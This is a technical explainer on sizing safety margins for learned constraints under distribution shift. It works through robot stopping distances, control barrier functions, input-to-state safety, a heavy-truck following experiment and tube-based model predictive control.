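# Safety margins for learned constraints under distribution shift

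## What a safety margin on a learned constraint is

A safety margin is the distance between a limit that must hold and a stricter limit that engineers design or train a system to keep. They leave this distance because the conditions a system meets in use never quite match the ones they planned for. Setting a margin is harder for a learned constraint, which is a limit on behaviour that a system acquired from data or training rather than from an explicit rule. For example, a warehouse robot may learn by trial and error to keep away from people, and a language model may be trained to refuse dangerous requests. Both constraints can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in deployment.

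A blood glucose level below 70 mg/dL is clinically too low. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied programs that recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Many programs that met their safety limits on the patients used in training violated them on new patients, so the researchers added a check that treats any forecast below 80 mg/dL as unsafe. The extra 10 mg/dL is a safety margin that allows for errors in the forecast.

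Suppose a wheeled robot has learned, on a dry floor, to stay at least one metre from people while it moves. It drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes as late as the limit allows. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, it needs 0.19 metres to stop, so it brakes 1.19 metres from a person in its path and stops one metre away. If the floor is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.15, the stopping distance grows to 0.76 metres. The same policy still brakes at 1.19 metres, so the robot stops only 0.43 metres from the person. To stop one metre away on the wet floor, it would have needed to learn a limit of 1.57 metres on the dry floor.

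That figure assumes the person is standing still. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* (2023) gives a separation formula in which the gap shrinks during braking by the stopping time multiplied by the sum of half the robot's speed and the person's full speed. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 0.60 metres on the dry floor and 2.40 metres on the wet one. The wet floor therefore requires an extra 1.80 metres, about three times the extra distance needed for a person standing still.

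### Safe sets and cost budgets

Control theorists write a limit of this sort as a function h of the system's state x, which includes whatever affects what happens next, such as positions and speeds. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as all states with h(x) ≥ 0; its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the robot, h(x) is the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same expression for a vehicle among other moving agents.

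A system that is in the safe set now may still be about to leave it. A robot 1.1 metres from a person and approaching at full speed satisfies h(x) ≥ 0, but it will cross the one-metre limit in less than a tenth of a second whatever it does. Ames and colleagues therefore require a safe set to be forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. The robot's designer can achieve this, at least for people who stand still, by shrinking the set so that h(x) is the distance to the person minus one metre minus the stopping distance at the current speed. The robot can always stay inside this smaller set on the dry floor but not on the wet floor, where the one-metre limit is the same but the robot needs more distance to stop than the formula assumes. Control barrier functions enforce invariance by restricting how fast h may fall, but Ames and colleagues note that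 noise and modelling errors might still push a real system out of the set.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, usually states the limit as a cost budget. Each step incurs a cost, for example 1 whenever the robot is too close to someone. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the task is to

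maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. Both totals usually count later steps for less.

A limit on expected total cost constrains only the average, so it can allow a few very bad runs. Ignoring discounting, a robot that completes 99 clean runs and then, in the hundredth, spends 100 steps too close to a person has an average cost of 1 per run, and so meets a budget of 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that the budget permits very costly states as long as the chance of reaching them is small. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) accordingly puts expected-cost limits on the weakest of three levels of safety, below limits that hold with a stated probability and limits that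 hold at every step. A margin worked out for one level cannot simply be used for another. For example, halving the budget lowers the average cost allowed but does not specifically limit the cost of the worst run.

### Written, inferred and internalized limits

Designers write some constraints down. The one-metre rule is of this kind, and the engineer who wants a margin on it changes a number.

Other constraints are learned from data. The methods that Liu and colleagues survey infer them from experts' behaviour. The program first looks for the best route with no constraints. If its route crosses a region that the expert's route avoids, it marks the region as forbidden, plans again, and repeats until its behaviour matches the expert's. This suits limits that are hard to state well. In the survey's example, the right gap between cars merging on a highway depends on speed, congestion and weather.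 But the expert may have avoided a region for a reason other than a prohibition, and Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most of the methods they cover deal with this by assuming that the goal is known.

A third group of constraints is internalized, meaning that they are encoded in the policy itself and no separate component enforces them. In one experiment by Achiam and colleagues, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. The region had no walls, and its edge was represented only by a constraint signal during training. After training, whatever the robots had learned of the limit was stored in the weights of a neural network. A person wrote the original rule, but the deployed policy holds only an approximation of it.

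An engineer can shift an inferred boundary inward by half a metre, but an internalized boundary has no line to shift, so the margin has to come from training or from a runtime shield, a separate component that checks the policy's actions. Achiam and colleagues used training to build in what they call "a factor of safety". They added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost function, so that the policy was penalized for coming close to an unsafe state as well as for entering one. The added term almost completely compensated for their algorithm's approximation errors. This margin was meant for errors in training, and the experiments did not test it in changed surroundings.

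### Four kinds of shift

The mopped floor is a shift in dynamics because the same action in the same state now has a different result. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, includes friction, gravity, wind and pushes in this category. The shift for the diabetes programs was also in dynamics, since their new patients absorbed and used insulin differently.

A shift in inputs changes what the system perceives but not the physics. Poor light, a blurred lens or a new camera angle can make a person look further away than they are. Some changes can affect both perception and physics. *RobustRLlib* notes that moving an object may change the dynamics and the task as well as the image.

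The policy can also cause a shift itself. A robot that copies human demonstrations is trained only on the states that competent humans get into. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp produces a view that no demonstration contained, so the robot's next action is a guess. Such errors compound. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) restates a bound by Ross and Bagnell, under which a copied policy that errs with probability at most ε in the states the expert visits can have an extra cost as high as T²ε over T steps. With one error per thousand steps and a task of a hundred steps, simple counting gives 0.1 errors per run, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10. Many tasks stay far below the bound, but it explains why a low error on held-out demonstrations can be poor evidence about behaviour in use. In *Feedback in Imitation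 Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues attribute this divergence to the feedback between a policy's decisions and its later inputs.

Finally, an adversary can choose the shift. Unlike the first three kinds, this one is aimed at the system's weak points. A mild version exists in image recognition, where researchers have collected natural photographs by keeping those that a model got wrong. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) used such photographs to test models that return a set of candidate labels, with a threshold meant to include the true label 90% of the time. The sets included it 82% to 87% of the time for CLIP models and 74% to 88% for SigLIP models. Within each family, larger models did better, but none reached the target. The photographs are a fixed collection, whereas a live adversary would keep searching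 for weak points after each repair.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts differently, by the component that changed: the starting state, the observations, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the dynamics or the reward. It treats a learned policy's drift into unfamiliar states as an effect rather than a shift, since nothing in the environment changed. That classification is better for diagnosis, but a safety margin must absorb the policy's drift whatever its origin, so the drift has to count when sizing the margin. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats this drift alongside shifts from an uncertain environment because both can carry a drone into an unsafe region. Under either classification, success against one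 shift is no evidence of robustness to another, since the ranking of learning methods in Wibowo and colleagues' experiments changed with the component that shifted.

### The size of the margin

How far inside the limit should a system stay, then? It helps to split the required margin into three parts:

margin = error in the learned boundary + (gain × size of the shift) + allowance for statistical uncertainty about both

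The gain is the amount of constraint violation that a given size of disturbance can cause.

For the robot, the first part includes misjudging where the person is. In a feasibility study of a robot arm that slows when a person comes near, Bricher and Müller (2025) compared several camera-based detectors with a motion-capture system. The best detector judged depth to within 0.15 metres when the person was less than four metres from the camera. Beyond five metres, errors could exceed half a metre. We use 0.15 metres for the first part.

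The second part comes from the puddle. Stopping distance is v²/(2g) multiplied by 1/μ, where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction coefficient. If we measure the shift as the change in 1/μ, mopping the floor produces a shift of 5. The gain, v²/(2g), is 0.115 metres at 1.5 metres per second, and multiplying it by the shift gives the 0.57 metres found earlier. At half the speed the gain is a quarter as large, so an engineer who cannot keep the floor dry can still reduce the extra stopping distance by slowing the robot down.

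The third part covers the chance that these numbers are wrong. Bricher and Müller measured a single person, and their error bound is the average error plus one standard deviation, which roughly one measurement in six would exceed if the errors were normally distributed. The friction value is a guess. If a wet floor can have a coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the robot needs another 0.38 metres. Using that as the allowance brings the sum to 1.10 metres, so the robot should have learned to keep 2.1 metres from a person standing still.

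The split is a way to organize what follows, not a theorem, though parts of it resemble proved results. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability of a violation after a shift by α + Lδ, where α is the probability before the shift, δ is the size of the shift and L is the sensitivity of safety to it. The bound holds if the dynamics and costs change at most in proportion to the shift. *GRIT* (2025) likewise separates the size of a shift from the predictor's sensitivity to it, but for prediction errors. In general, though, gains can grow with the disturbance, and the three errors can compound. They can also partly cancel, in which case adding up the worst cases requires a larger margin than necessary. The third part loses most of its meaning against an adversary, because a quantity estimated from random samples is little guide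 to a case that someone has picked.

### The price of a margin, and margins in the wrong variable

Too large a margin also hurts performance. In a corridor two metres wide, a robot that must keep 2.1 metres from people can never pass anyone. Bricher and Müller studied a factory task in which a robot arm tightens screws next to a worker. A common practice is to always run the arm at the lowest speed that any situation could require. Adjusting the speed to the measured distance cut the cycle time by up to 35% compared with that practice, and by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner, which estimates distance more cautiously. The test involved one worker and one task, so the percentages are only indicative.

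A margin tends to sacrifice a lot of reward because the reward often lies right at the limit. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, agents would have earned the most by leaving the permitted region, and in the simpler tasks the trained policies ended up almost exactly at the limit. Optimization tends to use up any slack that could increase reward, so a margin will rarely appear unless the designer asks for one. A crude method, such as a fixed penalty for violations, can also fail. When Achiam and colleagues replaced the limit with such a penalty, a four-legged robot committed massive violations at a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward at a weight of 5.

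All of this assumes that the margin is in the right variable. Suppose everyone in the training warehouse wore an orange vest, and the robot learned to keep its distance from orange. Its behaviour in training would look perfect. But raising the learned distance from one metre to three would not protect a visitor in a grey coat, because the robot keeps no distance from that visitor at all. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the general fault, in which a policy relies on something that is merely correlated with the expert's reasons for acting. This does no harm while the correlation lasts but can be catastrophic once it breaks. Giving the policy more information sometimes made its imitation worse, because it added more of these misleading correlations. Neither a wider margin nor further tests under training conditions will expose the fault. A test would have to include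 people without vests, or vests without people.

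## How input-to-state safety measures the effect of a disturbance

Once a limit is expressed in the right variable, the designer still has to choose the size of its margin. For systems that engineers can describe with equations, they can calculate it using input-to-state safety, a method from control theory. The method bounds how far a disturbance of a given size can push the system outside its safe set, and the designer then tightens the limit by that amount.

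### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h has to satisfy a condition on its rate of change. In every state, the controller must have at least one action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly, near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A controller that always picks such an action keeps h above a decaying exponential, which approaches zero but never crosses it.

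Suppose the warehouse robot could change its speed instantly, so that h is the distance to a stationary person minus one metre. With α = 1 per second, the condition caps the robot's approach speed at h metres per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is three metres away and up to 0.5 metres per second at 1.5 metres, and it must stop at one metre.

Suppose a fault carries the robot forward 0.3 metres per second faster than the controller commands. At one metre the command is zero, but the robot still moves forward. Past the limit, h is negative, so the condition requires the controller to command a retreat. At 0.7 metres the commanded retreat of 0.3 metres per second cancels the fault, and the robot stays there, 0.3 metres over the limit. The violation equals the size of the fault divided by α.

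Input-to-state safety (ISSf) generalizes this behaviour. In the definition that Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give, a safe set is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance of size at most δ, the enlarged set

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0

is forward invariant. The gain function γ is zero at zero and strictly increasing, and γ(δ) is an upper bound on the violation. For the faulty robot, γ(δ) = δ/α. The definition is local, which means that it may hold only up to some maximum disturbance.

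Engineers already left buffers to allow for disturbances, but Kolathaya and Ames wrote that no existing work showed how to estimate how large a buffer should be. They cited robots that crossed the edges of narrow lanes because of small sensing errors, and flying robots that collided because of delays.

### A safe controller that a small disturbance defeats

Kolathaya and Ames show why a proof of safety without disturbances can be worth little. Their example is a system with one state variable x and one control input u,

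dx/dt = −x + x²u,

and the limit x ≤ 2, so h(x) = 2 − x. Doing nothing is safe. With u = 0 the state simply decays towards zero.

Suppose the actuator adds a constant disturbance of 1 to the command. Then dx/dt = x² − x, which equals 2 at the boundary x = 2, so the state crosses the limit and reaches infinity after about 0.69 units of time. Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023) rework the example in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* and find that the state diverges once the product of state and input exceeds 1 in absolute value. Starting from x = 2, the state therefore stays within the limit under a constant disturbance of 0.4 but diverges under one of 0.6. The proof for the undisturbed system does not reveal this threshold.

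The remedy is to apply the control u = −x². With a disturbance d added, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = x + x⁴ − x²d = x + (x² − d/2)² − d²/4.

The squared term cannot be negative, and −h equals x − 2, which is always less than x. So dh/dt ≥ −h − δ²/4 for any disturbance of size at most δ. If h fell to −δ²/4, the right-hand side would be zero and h could fall no further. The state therefore never exceeds 2 + δ²/4, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of size at most 1.

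This works because the disturbance and the control act through the same channel. A unit of input changes h at a rate of x², which we call the input's leverage. The disturbance can reduce dh/dt by at most the leverage times δ, while the new control raises it by the leverage squared. The control therefore more than offsets the disturbance when leverage is high, and the disturbance has little effect when leverage is low. The largest net reduction in dh/dt is δ²/4, which occurs at a leverage of δ/2.

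However, the bound is loose. With the new control and a disturbance of 1, a state at x = 2 moves quickly back inside and never crosses the limit. The state can cross the limit only when the disturbance exceeds 4.5. A constant disturbance of 10 holds the state at about 3.1, while the bound allows it to reach 27. A margin sized from γ can therefore be many times larger than the system needs.

### From a bound to a margin

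Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let the designer adjust the strength of the added control by dividing it by a positive number ε. If s is the leverage, the added control now contributes s²/ε to dh/dt and the disturbance removes at most sδ. The difference is lowest at s = εδ/2, where it equals −εδ²/4. This gives

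dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4,

and the right-hand side reaches zero at

h* = −εδ²/(4α).

A system that starts in the safe set never falls below h*. Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation, so the gain grows with the size of the shift, unlike the fixed gain for the stopping distance on the wet floor.

To keep the system within the original limit, h(x) ≥ 0, the designer can make the controller enforce the stricter limit h(x) ≥ εδ²/(4α). The worst violation of the stricter limit then reaches h(x) = 0 but does not cross it. Alan and colleagues make the general point that the designer can choose a smaller set whose enlarged version still fits inside the safe set.

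A smaller ε shrinks the margin but strengthens the added control, which acts even when the system is in no danger. In a second example, Alan and colleagues use two state variables, the limit x₁ ≥ x₂, α = 1 and a disturbance that swings between −3 and 3. Cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the possible violation from 2.25 to 0.225. But by their equations, the system would then come to rest at x₁ = 11 instead of x₁ = 2 if there were no disturbance. With the original controller, it would rest at x₁ = 1.

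Their solution is to let ε grow with distance from the boundary, as

ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh),

so that the added control fades inside the safe set and strengthens outside it. The bound h* then appears on both sides of its own equation, h* = −ε₀e^(λh*)δ²/(4α), which a computer solves easily. With ε₀ = e⁻² and λ = 2, the possible violation in the same example is about 0.20, and the resting point is only 1.43. This tunable version gives a slightly better guarantee than ε = 0.1 did and hardly disturbs normal operation.

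### The truck experiment

The same group then built a controller for a full-size heavy truck without its trailer. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), the truck follows a car that sends its position, speed and acceleration by radio. The barrier function is the gap between them minus a required distance that depends on both speeds. This distance is 21.5 metres when both vehicles travel at 16 metres per second and 2 metres when both stand still.

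An ordinary cruise controller aimed for a gap of 25 metres at that speed. A runtime shield calculated the highest acceleration that the barrier condition allowed, with α = 0.1 per second, and the truck followed the lower of the two commands. This calculation assumed that the truck would accelerate exactly as commanded. In a simulation where that was true, the shield kept h above zero while the car ahead braked hard.

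The shield consistently failed on the road. To make the runs comparable, the researchers recorded one hard stop and streamed the recording to the truck as if it were live. A person steered the truck, and a real car drove ahead only to make the runs easier to see. The researchers calculated h from the recording, so a run could count as unsafe without a collision. h fell below zero with the cruise controller alone, and it still fell below zero with the shield because the truck's actual deceleration lagged behind the commands.

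The researchers treated the difference between commanded and actual acceleration as a disturbance instead of modeling the brakes and drivetrain in detail. The largest difference they saw was about 4 m/s², and they designed for 4.5 m/s². Because the bound depends on δ², the extra 0.5 m/s² raises the possible violation by 27% when ε is constant. Adding the measured disturbance to the simulation reproduced the failures, which supports their diagnosis.

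They then tested nine settings of the new controller, with three runs each:

| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance (m) | Measured minimum of h (m) | Guaranteed minimum of h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 |
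| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 |

The extra following distance is the increase over the intended 25 metres while the car ahead drove steadily, before it braked.

With ε = 0.8 and λ = 0, the formula gives a possible violation of up to 0.8 × 4.5² / (4 × 0.1) = 40.5 metres. The required distance at 16 metres per second is 21.5 metres, so the guarantee does not rule out a crash. In practice, the truck always kept at least 22.09 metres more than the required distance, but it did this by following at about 50 metres, twice the intended distance.

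The setting ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 worked much better. It cut the possible violation to 4.38 metres, kept the measured minimum at 0.35 metres and lengthened the following distance by 4.70 metres, or 19%. The guarantee still permits a collision, because the required distance is only 2 metres when both vehicles have stopped. Tightening the limit by 4.38 metres would rule this out in theory, but would lengthen the following distance further. Alan and colleagues did not tighten the limit in the experiment, so the evidence that the truck kept to its original limit comes from the measurement rather than the theorem.

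The guarantees were also a poor guide to which settings kept the limit. The strongest guarantee, −3.80 metres, belongs to a setting that broke the limit, while a setting with a guarantee of −202.50 metres kept it. All five settings that added at least 4.34 metres of following distance kept the limit, and all four that added 3.54 metres or less broke it. These results suggest that the truck needed about four more metres of room and that the settings differed mainly in whether they provided it, but nine settings in one manoeuvre are too few to establish a rule.

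Raising λ strengthens the added control outside the true limit and weakens it inside. This can improve the guarantee, which depends on how strongly the controller acts at the edge of the enlarged set, outside the limit. It can also make the run worse, because a good run depends on what the controller does earlier, while the truck is still safe.

### What the disturbance must be like

These figures depend on the disturbance never exceeding 4.5 m/s². The researchers measured it during the same hard stop they later used as the test. A loaded trailer, a wet road or worn brakes could each cause a larger disturbance, and the experiment included none of them. The lag also depends on the controller, since one that brakes earlier or harder sends different commands. The experiment shows that the method can absorb a disturbance engineers have already measured, which is easier than absorbing one that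 appears only in deployment.

*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) contrasts ISSf with robust control barrier functions, which keep the original set safe but require knowing the largest disturbance in advance. ISSf has an advantage when that bound is wrong, because a disturbance larger than expected increases the violation gradually. A designer still has to choose a value for δ to turn γ(δ) into a margin.

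The theory also assumes that the controller can apply as much force as the formula requires. For the best truck setting, the added term alone requires at least 12.7 m/s² of extra braking at the edge of the enlarged set, if the truck is moving at least as fast as the car. In the 2021 simulations, Alan and colleagues limited the truck's braking to 6 m/s². Near the edge, the guarantee therefore relies on more braking than the truck can produce, and the shortfall would count as a further disturbance.

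In the form given here, the disturbance must also enter through the control input. The truck's lag does, since it alters the acceleration that the controller commands. A person stepping towards the warehouse robot does not, because the step changes the distance directly, while the brakes act only on the robot's speed. Krstic extends the theory to disturbances that enter in other ways. In states where the control has no immediate effect on h, the system's own motion must then be enough to withstand the disturbance. Krstic also prefers the name "disturbance-to-state safety", because "input" usually means the control.

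A wet floor can instead reduce the effect of every braking command by a fraction, so the error grows with the command, including any extra braking meant to counter it. Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, point out that ISSf alone covers errors added to the command but not errors that multiply it. Their redesigned controller stays input-to-state safe if the control has at least half its expected effect, but it requires more control effort. That guarantee would not cover the warehouse robot, whose brakes have only a quarter of their expected effect on the wet floor.

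Lyu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every input-to-state safe system has a barrier function of the required kind. The method can therefore apply in principle to any such system, although the proof does not make the function easy to find.

The same reasoning can apply to a learned policy, such as a neural network that imitates an input-to-state safe controller. If the network's commands never differ from the controller's by more than δ, the network's error can be treated as the disturbance, and the same bound holds without a separate component to enforce the limit. But the error must stay within δ in every state the system reaches in use, not just in the training data. Under distribution shift, the error may grow in the states where nobody has measured it. If the barrier function h is also learned from data, its errors need a separate margin.

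### Margins that adapt to data

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to a more complex machine, using the same construction to control the whole body of a humanoid robot. Other researchers have tried to make the margin less conservative by replacing the fixed allowance for an unknown system with one that shrinks as the controller gathers data.

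*Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (Kim and Sloth, 2025) tests this approach on a robot arm that polishes an aluminium plate. The force on the plate has to stay between two limits, which change near the edges because less of the tool touches the surface. The controller has only inexact values for the contact's stiffness and damping. In simulation, for example, it used a stiffness of 1000 when the true value was 1400, and a damping of 10 when the true value was 70.

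The margin has one part for the input disturbance and another for the unknown parameters. The second part is half the square of the largest possible parameter error, multiplied by a weight that depends on how fast the controller adapts. The controller reduces this part by comparing each measurement with its model and discarding parameter values that could not have produced that measurement. This narrows the range of possible values and therefore the margin.

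Kim and Sloth set the target force outside the limits to test whether the controllers would intervene correctly. A barrier controller without the margin broke the limits in simulation and on the real arm, while their controller stayed within them. Narrowing the parameter range cut the excess caution, measured by the average value of h, by about 48% in simulation and 30% on the arm. The procedure needs an upper bound on the noise. If that bound is too low, the controller may discard the true parameter value and use too small a margin.

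Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, also handle limits on the control input. Their controller predicts where the system would go if it switched to a backup controller already certified as safe. It estimates the unknown parameters as it runs, and it tightens the safety conditions according to certified bounds on the estimation error and the sensitivity of the predicted path to that error. They prove that the system stays safe under both parameter uncertainty and input limits. The method also covers uncertainty about how strongly the control acts, which is the problem the wet floor creates.

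A margin can shrink to zero even if the controller never learns the true parameters. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) run a reference model alongside the real system and size the buffer from the current difference between the two. The buffer grows when this difference is large, the parameters are very uncertain or the reference model is close to the limit. As the controller adapts, the difference goes to zero, and so does the buffer. Fisher and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limit throughout, and demonstrate the method in simulation.

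This removes the lasting restriction of a fixed margin, but the designer must know a range that contains the true parameters. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay constant, so it would not cover a floor that someone mops after the buffer has shrunk.

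## How tube-based control tightens limits to absorb error

Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead, whereas the barrier controllers described above check only how fast h is changing now. At each time step, an MPC controller uses a model of the system to find the sequence of commands with the best predicted performance over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. Every command and predicted state must stay within its limit. The controller applies the first command, measures the new state and plans again.

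Replanning corrects errors only after they occur, which can be too late to protect a limit. The best plan often runs right along the limit, so a small push in the wrong direction carries the system past it before the next plan starts. Tube-based MPC, which Brunke and colleagues describe as a common approach to robust MPC, computes a tube around the planned path that contains the real path for every disturbance within an assumed bound. The designer then uses constraint tightening, which means planning against a stricter limit so that the true limit holds everywhere in the tube.

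### From the error equation to a stricter limit

The standard version assumes a linear model,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

where x is the current state, u is the command, x⁺ is the state one step later, and w is a disturbance from a known set W. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how it responds to commands.

The planner first ignores the disturbance and chooses a nominal path z with commands v, so that z⁺ = Az + Bv. A feedback rule with gain K then pulls the true state back towards this path by applying the command u = v + K(x − z). If e = x − z is the error, subtracting the nominal equation from the true one gives

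e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w.

The planned commands v cancel out. The error therefore follows the same rule whatever the plan is, and an engineer can bound it before the system ever runs. The bound is a set S that the error cannot leave. Wherever in S the error is now, it must still be in S one step later for every disturbance in W:

(A + BK)S ⊕ W ⊆ S,

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.

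The last step subtracts this set from the limits. If X is the safe set and U is the set of commands that the machine can carry out, the plan must satisfy

z ∈ X ⊖ S and v ∈ U ⊖ KS.

Here X ⊖ S is the set of points that remain in X no matter which error in S is added. If h is linear, the first condition requires h(z) to be at least the largest drop in h that an error in S can cause. The second condition reserves part of the available command for corrections. The truck's barrier controller had no such reserve, so its guarantee could rely on more braking than the truck could produce.

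### How contraction sets the margin

With one state variable, A + BK is a single number, φ, and the error equation becomes e⁺ = φe + w. Suppose that φ is positive and that no disturbance is larger than δ. An error that starts at zero can reach δ after one step and δ + φδ after two. After i steps it can reach

r_i = δ(1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(i−1)).

If φ is below 1, the feedback shrinks the error and this sum never exceeds δ/(1 − φ), which is the required margin. The margin is 2δ when φ = 0.5 and 10δ when φ = 0.9.

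The faulty robot moves forward 0.3 metres per second faster than commanded. If it corrects its course ten times a second, each step adds at most 0.03 metres of error. Feedback that removes half the error at each step requires a margin of 0.06 metres, while feedback that removes a tenth requires 0.30 metres. In both cases the corrections can use up to 0.3 metres per second, the speed that cancels the fault, so a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second can use only 1.2 metres per second in its plans.

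The margin behaves very differently once φ reaches 1. The table gives the largest possible error as a multiple of δ:

| φ | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.815 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | none |

At φ = 1 nothing corrects the error, so it grows in proportion to the horizon. The faulty robot would need a margin of 0.6 metres to plan two seconds ahead and 3 metres to plan ten seconds ahead. At φ = 1.1 each error grows on its own, as when a balancing robot starts to tip over, and the margin grows exponentially with the horizon. Replanning from the measured state resets the error to zero at the start of each plan, but the far end of a long plan still needs the wide margin.

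The value 0.815 comes from a small two-wheeled robot that balances upright, which Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026), in *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied under three controllers. The assumed disturbance is an error of up to 0.075 volts in a motor command that can reach 2.2 volts. The size of the tube follows

r_(i+1) = 0.815 r_i + r_1,

so it levels off at about 5.4 times the one-step error. The plan covers 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds, by which time the tube has reached 98% of its final size.

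However, the condition that Fici and colleagues use to choose the feedback guarantees only that the square of the error shrinks to 0.815 of its previous value, so the error itself may shrink only to √0.815, or about 0.90. That raises the upper bound to about 10.3 times the one-step error, so a tube calculated with 0.815 may be little more than half as wide as the guarantee requires. When contraction is weak, a small mistake in φ greatly changes the margin.

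### When no plan satisfies the stricter limit

A safe plan is of little use if the controller cannot find another one at the next step. Control theorists call a planning problem recursively feasible if, whenever it has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next, for every disturbance in W.

*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) proves this property for a tube that starts at the measured state and widens along the plan. The proof reuses the old plan. In the scalar case, the plan must leave a margin of δ(1 + φ + φ²) at a moment three steps ahead. One step later, that moment is only two steps ahead, and the required margin is δ(1 + φ). The difference, φ²δ, equals the largest effect that the disturbance in the intervening step can still have by then. The rest of the old plan, with its feedback corrections, therefore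 satisfies the new limits.

That leaves the new plan one step short. The designer therefore requires every plan to end in a terminal set, where a fixed feedback rule can supply the missing step and keep the system within its limits indefinitely despite the disturbances. For the warehouse robot among people who stand still, the terminal set could be positions where it can stop and wait. If the controller finds a plan at the start, it can then find one at every later step, as long as the disturbances stay within W.

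The proof applies only if a first plan exists. Suppose the centre of the robot must stay at least half a metre from each wall of a corridor two metres wide, which leaves a strip one metre wide. If disturbances also push the robot sideways by up to 0.03 metres per step and φ = 0.9, the tube extends 0.30 metres to each side, and the plan can use the middle 0.40 metres of the strip. With φ = 0.95, the tube extends 0.60 metres to each side, which makes it wider than the strip. X ⊖ S is then empty and no plan qualifies, even if the robot is standing safely in the middle of the corridor.

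An empty set means that the controller cannot guarantee the limit with this feedback and this disturbance bound, which leaves the robot without a plan. The engineer can improve the feedback, reduce the disturbances by slowing the robot down, or provide a fallback such as stopping. The engineer can also soften the limit, which lets the planner exceed it for a penalty. A soft limit always yields a plan, but like a cost budget, it provides only the weakest of the three levels of safety.

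Fici and colleagues softened the limits on their balancing robot's speed and tilt. They simulated 5,000 starting states under a simple feedback law with no planning, an ordinary MPC controller and an MPC controller with tightened limits. Each controller recovered from the same 58.48% of these states, so tightening did not reduce the range of recoverable states. However, the result is weak evidence about tightening's value as a margin, because the researchers counted recoveries of balance rather than violations of the limits. Many runs also began in violation, since the starting speeds and tilts ranged up to twice the limits.

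### Learning the disturbance set

An engineer who is unsure of W will tend to choose a large set, and the resulting tube may leave few workable plans. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses data to choose a smaller one. After each step, the controller calculates the disturbance that occurred by subtracting the state its model predicted from the measured state. Starting from a set W that is certain to contain every possible disturbance, it then finds the smallest shifted and shrunken copy that contains all those observed so far. The tube shrinks in the same proportion, so the controller can update it quickly. Such a tube is called rigid because its cross-section is the same at every step of the plan.

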